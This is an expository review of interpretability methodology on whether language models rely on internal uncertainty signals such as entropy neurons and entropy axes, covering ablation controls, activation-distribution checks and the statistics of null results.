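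Calibration worsened more than the loss. In GPT-2 Medium, average prediction entropy was about 12% lower than in the original model, and the calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.019 as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) GPT-2 XL was sometimes extremely overconfident. On a broader collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with about 2.5 for the control, even though its median loss was close to the original model's. Very few sequences caused the difference, and the problem disappeared when the researchers excluded text with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

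With the divisor fixed, replacing the activations of GPT-2 Medium's three main entropy neurons with their averages no longer changed the loss. This largely follows from fixing the divisor, so the result confirms how the neurons worked but doesn't show how much the model depended on them.

Loss increased only slightly, so GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without these neurons. It is less clear whether it can also be well calibrated without them. The researchers changed every normalization step, not just the last, and suspect that the overconfidence has other causes as well. Even ordinary fine-tuning had greatly weakened the neurons' effect. A more specific test would fix only the final divisor and compare the result with a model that had the same fine-tuning. That test would still start from a model that had learned with entropy neurons, so testing whether they help a model learn calibration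 would require training from scratch.

### Why one checkpoint can mislead

The effect of removing a signal can change during training, and even reverse. *Copying Before Suppression* followed Pythia models on the name-completion task, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the repeated name. The researchers replaced the model's residual stream at the second mention of that name with activations from a prompt that had a different name in that position.

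| Checkpoint | Right name's lead, unedited | After replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

Replacing the activations with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, so the effects came from losing the original state rather than from gaining a new name. That state was harmful early in training and essential at the end. If its effect changed gradually, replacing it at some point in between would have made no average difference. A researcher who tested only that checkpoint could have concluded that the state was irrelevant.

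The reversal happened because other parts of the model had changed. Early in training, some attention heads copied the repeated name to the output, while the head that later suppressed that name was barely active. The suppressing head gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 93% at the end of training. When the researchers put that head's final weights into the early model, the right name's lead over the repeated name rose from −0.753 to +0.849.

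An uncertainty signal could similarly have no effect until later layers learn to use it. Researchers could look for this in Pythia-410M without training anything, because each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. They could refit the entropy axis at each checkpoint, remove it and measure calibration. This would show when the model depended on the axis, but they would have to block the axis during training to find out whether the model needed it to learn.

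### Small models with exact posteriors

Training a language model from scratch many times is expensive, and nobody knows the correct uncertainty for ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues avoided both problems by training transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on tasks whose exact Bayesian posterior can be calculated.

In one task, the model sees pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. If no input repeats, 21 − k equally likely outputs remain after k − 1 pairs, so the exact entropy is log₂(21 − k) and depends only on position in the sequence. An "entropy axis" in this model could just as well be a position counter, so the task is a poor test of whether a model uses uncertainty.

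A hidden Markov model gives a better test. A hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Suppose the weather is rainy or sunny and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. People carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 20% of sunny ones. If both kinds of weather are equally likely at first, seeing umbrellas raises the probability of rain to

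0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The probability of rain the next day is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69, and the probability of seeing umbrellas again is about 0.68. The entropy of the umbrella prediction is 0.90 bits. A different sequence of the same length would give a different entropy, so we can distinguish a signal for uncertainty from one that only counts observations.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a nine-layer transformer on sequences of 20 observations, with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence used new probabilities and began with a description of them. They also intervened on the architecture by training a version with attention switched off in the top two layers.

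| Observations | Error, full model | Error, no attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits |
| 50 | 0.029 bits | 1.79 bits |

At the training length, the restricted model's error is 21 times as large but still tiny. Its failure on longer sequences suggests that it learned a different method, which works only near the training length. An experiment that blocked an uncertainty signal and tested only 20 observations could miss the same kind of failure.

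Comparing architectures gives only weak evidence that uncertainty representations matter. On this task, a linear probe recovered 40% of the variation in exact entropy from the last layer of Mamba, whose error was 0.024 bits. In an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, the probe recovered 0.4% and the error was 0.411 bits. The LSTM's lack of an uncertainty representation may have caused its larger error, or both may have resulted from a failure to track the hidden state.

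In the matching task, the entropy axis developed late. After 100,000 training steps, the attention outputs for low-entropy predictions were bunched together. By step 150,000, they had spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy, and the model's error at late positions had fallen. The researchers think the new arrangement made the predictions more precise. Preventing this arrangement from forming during those last 50,000 steps would test this directly.

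### An experiment with the entropy axis removed

None of the three papers by Agarwal and colleagues removes the entropy axis during training, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The hidden-Markov task would suit this experiment well because the exact entropy is available at every position and the models are small enough to train many times.

The researcher would first train about ten ordinary models from different random starting weights. For each one, they would train further copies from the same starting weights on the same data, with a different intervention in each copy:

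- **Entropy removal.** Every few hundred steps, fit new linear probes that predict the exact entropy from the residual stream at each layer. Remove enough directions that a fresh linear probe fails, and keep them removed at all layers and positions until the next fit.
- **Random removal.** Remove the same number of random directions on the same schedule.
- **Size-matched removal.** Remove directions that carry as much variance as the entropy directions but do not predict entropy.
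- **Fixed removal.** Take the entropy directions from the end of the ordinary run and remove only these from the first step onwards, as Honarvar did with modes.

The directions need to be refitted because a new model has no entropy axis, and the axis may move as the model learns. Everything else also needs to stay identical, because an intervention could easily seem to do great harm if its training settings differed too. Agarwal and colleagues report an error of 0.049 bits for a second transformer of almost the same size as the one in the table, over 600 times that model's error.

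The main outcome would be the average entropy error in bits at 20, 30 and 50 observations. The researcher should also compare the full distributions, since a model can have the right entropy while favouring the wrong symbol. Recording the error throughout training would distinguish a model that learns slowly from one that stops improving.

In this task, no intervention can remove all information about uncertainty without also removing information the model needs to do the task. The model's belief about the hidden state determines the entropy, so any model with an accurate belief also encodes the entropy, even if only nonlinearly. The experiment can therefore test whether a model needs an explicit, linearly readable uncertainty signal, but not whether it needs information about uncertainty at all.

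After training, the researcher would use new linear and nonlinear probes at every layer to check whether the signal had moved, including to sites that the intervention did not touch, such as queries, keys and MLP hidden units. If a probe found a relocated signal, they would remove it at test time to see whether the model depended on it. They would also remove the entropy directions from the ordinary models, both with and without further training, to answer the other two questions.

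### When training finds another encoding

The main objection to this experiment is that training may simply build the same signal somewhere else. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, give an equation that shows why this is likely. For a single attention head, one step of training changes the value vector at position j by

Δvⱼ = −η Σ aᵢⱼeᵢ

where η is the learning rate, aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i gives to position j, and eᵢ is the error signal at position i. Blocking a direction u removes only the part of each error signal along u. Unless the whole sum lies along u, the value vectors keep changing in other directions that reduce the loss. The loss rewards accurate probabilities, wherever the model stores the information behind them.

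Training can change the direction that represents a signal even when nothing blocks the old one. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A linear probe perfectly distinguished reasoning questions from factual ones in both models, but the directions separating the two kinds of question had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45 between models. Removing the old direction from the new model would therefore leave 89% of the length of a signal along the new one. The questions were easy to tell apart, since a classifier using only their words had an AUROC of 0.991, and Nabi did not test whether either model used the distinction. Still, the result shows why removing one fixed direction throughout training may not stop a model from representing a signal.

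Relocation would also be a problem in a similar experiment on stated confidence. A researcher could train two copies of Gemma to state well-calibrated confidence, and in one of them remove the confidence direction at the newline after the answer. The last answer token appears to hold overlapping information, at least for error detection, so that copy could learn to use the token instead. Equal calibration would then show that Gemma doesn't need the confidence direction at the newline, but not that it can state calibrated confidence without an earlier assessment of its answer.

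In the hidden-Markov experiment, the search for a relocated signal determines what each result would mean.

| Result of entropy removal | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Error matches the controls, and no linear signal appears elsewhere | The model can learn the task without an explicit entropy signal |
| Error matches the controls, but a linear signal appears elsewhere | The blocked encoding is unnecessary, but the signal itself may be needed |
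| Error falls more slowly than in the controls but reaches the same level | The signal speeds up learning, or the repeated removals disrupt it |
| Error stays higher than in the controls | The model needs the signal to learn the task well with this architecture and amount of training |
| Error is higher only on long sequences | The model learned a method that is less general |

Even the first result would prove only that another solution exists. Ordinary models may still rely on their entropy axis because training happened to find an axis-based solution first. Removing the axis from ordinary models after training is a better test of whether they rely on it. If those models fail without the axis but recover quickly with more training, they depended on a particular encoding that was easy to replace.

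A persistent failure would be the most informative result, but also the easiest to misread, because the entropy directions may carry part of the model's belief about the hidden state. Removing them would then remove information the model needs for any accurate prediction. The researcher could check this by probing for the belief. If a probe recovers the belief as well as it does in the controls and the entropy error is still higher, losing the uncertainty signal becomes a much better explanation.

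If the signal moves to a new encoding, the researcher can block that too and train again. But the residual stream in these models has only 256 dimensions, so after enough rounds the random and size-matched controls would start to fail too. The researcher could then no longer tell whether a model failed because it lacked an uncertainty signal or because it had too few dimensions left.

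## Controls, normal activation ranges and the precision of a null result

An experiment must be able to detect a modest effect before unchanged behaviour counts as evidence that a model doesn't use an uncertainty signal, even if researchers have removed the signal completely and ruled out every other route. Whether it can detect one depends on the control they compare the intervention with and on how much their measurements vary between prompts.

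### Why a random direction is a weak control

Agarwal and colleagues compared removing Pythia-410M's entropy axis with removing a random axis. Before fitting the entropy axis, they standardized each of the value vector's 1,024 entries to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 1,024. Removing a random axis therefore removes 1/1,024 of the variance on average, or about 0.1%. In Pythia's last layer, the first principal component accounted for 79.6% of the variance on prompts from mixed subjects, about 800 times as much.

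According to one passage in the paper, the researchers also made the random axis perpendicular to the entropy axis. If the entropy axis held 79.6% of the variance, only 20.4% would remain for all perpendicular directions, and removing a random one would remove about 0.02% of the total on average. The exact ratio between the variance removed along the entropy axis and along the random axis is uncertain, because the researchers fitted the entropy axis on word-labelling prompts, and the first component's share on mixed prompts is given elsewhere in the paper as only 12% to 25%. Even at 12%, the entropy axis would hold over 100 times as much variance as an average random direction.

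*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a similar but smaller gap. Across five representations, a learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%.

A control this weak can make general damage look specific to uncertainty, so it is mainly a problem for positive results. It also makes one Pythia result odd, because cutting random axes at five layers improved calibration even though it probably removed very little. The paper gives no confidence interval for the improvement, so it may be due to chance.

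Random directions are a fairer control for steering, because adding 2u and adding 2r change an activation by the same length. Itai and colleagues used this control for their abstention directions but ran it only once, whereas they repeated their main experiments. Random directions can still affect behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along one random direction lowered the rate of the targeted type of story event by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The learned direction had a much larger effect, but a single random direction shows little about how much the effects of random directions vary.

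### Better controls

Random-direction controls can be improved by matching the variance they remove to that of the probe direction. Jiang chose random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Models lost at most 0.4% of their accuracy above chance when these directions were removed, so the amount of variance removed does not by itself explain the harm from removing some probe directions.

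This control would not work for Pythia's entropy axis if the last-layer figures apply, because no direction orthogonal to that axis has nearly as much variance. The second principal component held only about 20% of the total. Any direction whose variance is within 20% of the first component's would lie within about 31 degrees of that component, so ablating that direction would also remove much of the entropy coordinate.

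A researcher can match the size of the edit instead. The entropy cut subtracts (v·u)u from the value vector v. The control could subtract the same kind of amount along a random direction r perpendicular to u:

v′ = v − cr

where c is the entropy coordinate from another prompt. Over the whole set of prompts, the edits have the same sizes as the real cuts, at the same layer and token position, but each prompt keeps its own entropy coordinate. One difference remains, since the real cut shortens the value vector and the control usually lengthens it. The researcher should therefore check the final normalization factor, which can change predictive entropy by itself.

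Another option is to choose control directions that change the model's output on unrelated prompts about as much as the learned direction does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used such controls, along with directions fitted to shuffled labels and random directions of the same length. Steering along the learned direction moved the targeted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three types of control had effects near zero.

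Removing the direction for a different decodable concept tests whether removing any meaningful information would have had the same effect. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed the answer in any of three models. The concept has to be irrelevant to the task, so sentiment would be a poor choice for the Pythia experiment, where the model needs it to judge whether a word's label fits.

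Sentiment was a more suitable control in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026). Steering along a sentiment direction barely changed calibration compared with steering along an ambiguity direction, but the ambiguity direction did not consistently beat 20 random directions. Training models with an ambiguity subspace improved calibration. Training with a random subspace of the same size also improved it, but by less, so only the difference between the two improvements can be credited to ambiguity.

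The last kind of control restores a single coordinate after an ablation. Doing this immediately after ablating only that direction just recovers the original activation, so the control is more informative after ablating a whole component or a larger subspace. If restoring a prompt's own entropy coordinate repairs calibration, and inserting the coordinate from another prompt does not, that coordinate carries information the model can use.

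Comparison with random directions is essential because a partial repair may not be specific to the direction being tested. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) damaged a model's spatial reasoning by ablating layer 5, then added activity back at layer 6. Adding it along the axis being studied recovered 8.0 percentage points, while adding it along 22 random directions recovered 6.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8.

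### Ablating attention heads in GPT-2

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that an ablation can miss its target if the code makes the edit in the wrong place. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each layer. The layer joins their outputs into one vector, mixes them with an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Setting part of the vector to zero after this mixing does not remove a head.

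For example, suppose two heads produce 1 and 3, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, (4, −2). Removing the first head before the matrix is applied gives (3, −3). Setting the first entry to zero afterwards gives (0, −2), and the −2 still depends on both heads.

Huang found the second method in existing code and compared it with the correct one on a task where the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the ablation effects measured with the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the five most important heads under each method had no overlap. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem because they edited value vectors, which come before the output matrix.

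Accuracy was also a poor measure. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the sequences right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. It got 0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which could still change on both tasks.

Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on a separate 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five. None of these sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five. Matching layers was important because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where any ablation might do more damage.

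The heads clearly affected performance on the copying task, but the effect may not be specific to copying. It was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic, a difference that was not unusual among random sets of heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). An uncertainty experiment needs the same comparison with a task that does not depend on uncertainty.

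### Size-matched controls from a vision model

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* studies an image classifier, but its method can be applied to language models. The researchers replaced a block's output x with its average x̄, which adds the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the entries of Δ and added the result instead. If Δ is (3, 0, −4), the control might add (−4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and are added at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer points in the direction determined by the block's output.

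The content effect is accuracy under the control, which uses shuffled perturbations, minus accuracy under the real ablation. In the smallest model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while the shuffled perturbations lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The drop from the real ablation would normally suggest that the block was important, but here it reflected how sensitive that part of the network was to any disturbance.

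They used ten shuffles per block because a single shuffle can give a misleading result. For one block in Swin-T, an image model without Mamba layers, the content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten. As a second control, they flipped the signs of random entries, since shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small. The two controls gave similar results.

For the smallest model, the 90% interval for the average content effect was −0.044 to +0.016 points. This is within the ±0.10 margin that the researchers set after a pilot and before the main runs. The same test showed content effects of up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small, another image model, so it could detect an effect.

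The real and shuffled ablations had nearly the same effect on accuracy and on how highly the model ranked the correct class, but different effects on the probability it gave that class. The blocks therefore affected confidence in specific ways that accuracy did not show, so a null result on accuracy alone would be particularly misleading in a study of uncertainty.

### Do the edited activations stay normal?

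An intervention can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In it, a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They also found that three common methods, including patching along the difference between two averages, moved activations outside their natural distribution.

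| Measure | What the researcher calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | Length after the edit ÷ length before | A turn towards an unusual direction |
| Cosine | Angle between the activation before and after | A large change in a part that is normally small |
| Nearest natural sample | Distance to the closest activation from an ordinary prompt | Some directions normally vary much more than others |
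| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average, adjusted for how much each direction normally varies | Gaps between separate clusters of normal activations |

Each figure needs a baseline from ordinary prompts. Even with one, the norm ratio and cosine can be insensitive. In Gemma, for example, the activations from nearly all pairs of ordinary trials had a cosine close to 1. Suppose an activation is (100, 0), and its entries normally vary with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Adding 1 to the second entry changes the norm ratio and cosine by less than 0.0001 but moves that entry by ten standard deviations. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance for this reason and treats an activation as abnormal if it is further out than 95% of natural ones.

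An activation outside the normal range may be harmless if the change has no effect on later layers. But it can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance measures can detect this. Liu and Chen gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Because they had added the pathways themselves, they knew which of the interventions that gave the expected answer depended on one.

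On a task about gendered pronouns, two measures based on distance to nearby natural activations identified interventions that worked through a hidden pathway with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. These interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A short distance is therefore weak evidence that an intervention worked through the normal mechanism.

Liu and Chen had more success testing later layers. They forced each later neuron back into its range on ordinary prompts with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This identified the hidden pathways well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when individual neurons were out of range, but not reliably when only their combination was unusual. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being out of range.

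### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

The replacement value also affects how unusual the resulting activation is. Suppose a coordinate averages 25 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3. Setting it to zero moves it by about 25 on a typical prompt, which is more than eight standard deviations. Setting it to its mean moves it by about 3. Replacing it with its value from a random prompt, called resample ablation, moves it by about 4.2, because the difference between two independent values has a standard deviation √2 times as large.

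*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies between prompts. Zero ablation also removes what is constant, such as an average level that later layers expect. A resampled value is always within the normal range by itself, but it can mislead the model. For example, a model that relies on the coordinate would get a value indicating certainty on an uncertain prompt, so its calibration could become worse than if the information were missing.

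The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing a set of components with zeros, averages or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When researchers kept only those components and replaced everything else, predictions stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values.

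If a researcher computes the replacement average from the same prompts they test, each prompt's own value pulls its replacement slightly towards the original. With few prompts, this could make a real effect look smaller. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving each prompt out of its own average.

### No significant difference and no effect

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a non-significant result can simply mean that a study was too small. To support the claim that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to set a margin within which an effect counts as negligible, preferably before they see the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out larger effects in both directions. At the usual 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

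Suppose a researcher repeats the word-labelling experiment, running each prompt with the entropy cut and again with a matched control. The outcome is the calibration error after the cut minus the error after the control. Under the task's assumptions, eight identical labels lower the entropy of the next label by about 0.30 bits compared with no examples. The researcher decides in advance to treat an effect smaller than a tenth of this, 0.03 bits, as negligible.

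The table shows three hypothetical studies, each with an average difference of 0.006 bits and a standard deviation of 0.2 bits between prompts. The standard error is 0.2 ÷ √n, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the average.

| Prompts | 95% interval, in bits | 90% interval, in bits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.045 to 0.057 | −0.036 to 0.048 | Inconclusive |
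| 600 | −0.010 to 0.022 | −0.007 to 0.019 | Any effect is smaller than the margin |
| 6,000 | 0.001 to 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.010 | There is an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |

The first two studies both find "no significant difference" because their 95% intervals include zero, but only the second is evidence against a meaningful effect. The third finds a significant difference that the researcher had already decided was too small to matter.

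Researchers can estimate how many prompts they need before running a study. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses this formula. This detectable effect is 0.072 bits with 60 prompts and 0.023 bits with 600, so the smaller study would probably miss an effect as large as the margin.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested whether position affected Qwen3-4B's answers and reported one confirmed null and one unresolved result. The null was confirmed for free-form answers to 196 items, where the researchers could rule out an effect larger than their margin of 4.5 percentage points. The result was unresolved for multiple-choice answers, where they had fewer items and could rule out only effects larger than 15.2 points.

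If researchers have not set a margin in advance, they can report the smallest one that the data support, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls an exclusion bound. The data rule out effects larger than this bound, but readers still have to decide whether smaller ones would matter.

The margin also has to reflect how large an effect could have been. In MambaVision, some single ablations lowered accuracy by only about 0.10 points, so their content effects could hardly have been much larger than the margin. The researchers therefore also compared content effects with total damage, and by that measure the smallest MambaVision model was similar to Swin-T. For Pythia, one could first measure how much calibration worsens when the prompt contains no usable evidence, then set the margin as a fraction of that change.

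In the five-layer Pythia cut, calibration changed by less than 1%. The model's average error in the main experiments was 0.44 bits, so the change in error was probably under 0.005 bits, well inside the hypothetical margin. Without a confidence interval, though, we can't tell which larger effects the experiment ruled out.

### Repeated questions and searches over layers

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 600 prompts are 60 questions with ten paraphrases each, and the results for paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, so the 600 prompts give only as much precision as about 109 independent ones. The 90% interval widens to −0.025 to 0.037, which makes the second study in the table inconclusive.

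A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole questions. The researcher draws 60 questions at random with replacement, keeps the results for all of each question's paraphrases under both interventions, and recalculates the average difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of these averages give the 90% interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) similarly treats the prompt as the unit of analysis, because several answers to one prompt are not independent evidence.

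Searching many layers creates the opposite risk, a false positive. If removing the entropy axis had no effect at any of Pythia's 24 layers, independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 71% chance of finding at least one "significant" layer. The Holm correction limits this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 24, the next with 0.05 ÷ 23, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* did not count two effects as significant because their corrected p-values were 0.0549, even though their 95% intervals excluded zero.

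Failing a corrected test is even weaker evidence that there is no effect than failing an ordinary one, because the correction makes real effects harder to detect. To claim that the cut has no meaningful effect at any layer, a researcher must show that the 90% interval at every layer lies inside the margin. An average over layers is not enough, since harm at some layers can cancel improvement at others. In Swin-T, eight of the 12 blocks had significant content effects, six in one direction and two in the other, but the average was only 0.07 points.

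The search should also use different data from the final test. The layer with the largest effect in one sample probably owes some of that effect to chance, so the effect will tend to shrink in another sample. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction on one half of the items and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that the procedure found much the same direction each time.

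Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can produce a misleading null even with separate data. In Jiang's bracket task, probes decoded the nesting depth perfectly at several consecutive layers, so the choice of layer depended on how the code broke ties. In a small Mamba model, the selected layer was layer 2 in some training runs, where the cut removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance, and layer 3 in others, where it removed none. Jiang solved this by taking the earliest layer whose probe accuracy was within half a percentage point of the best.
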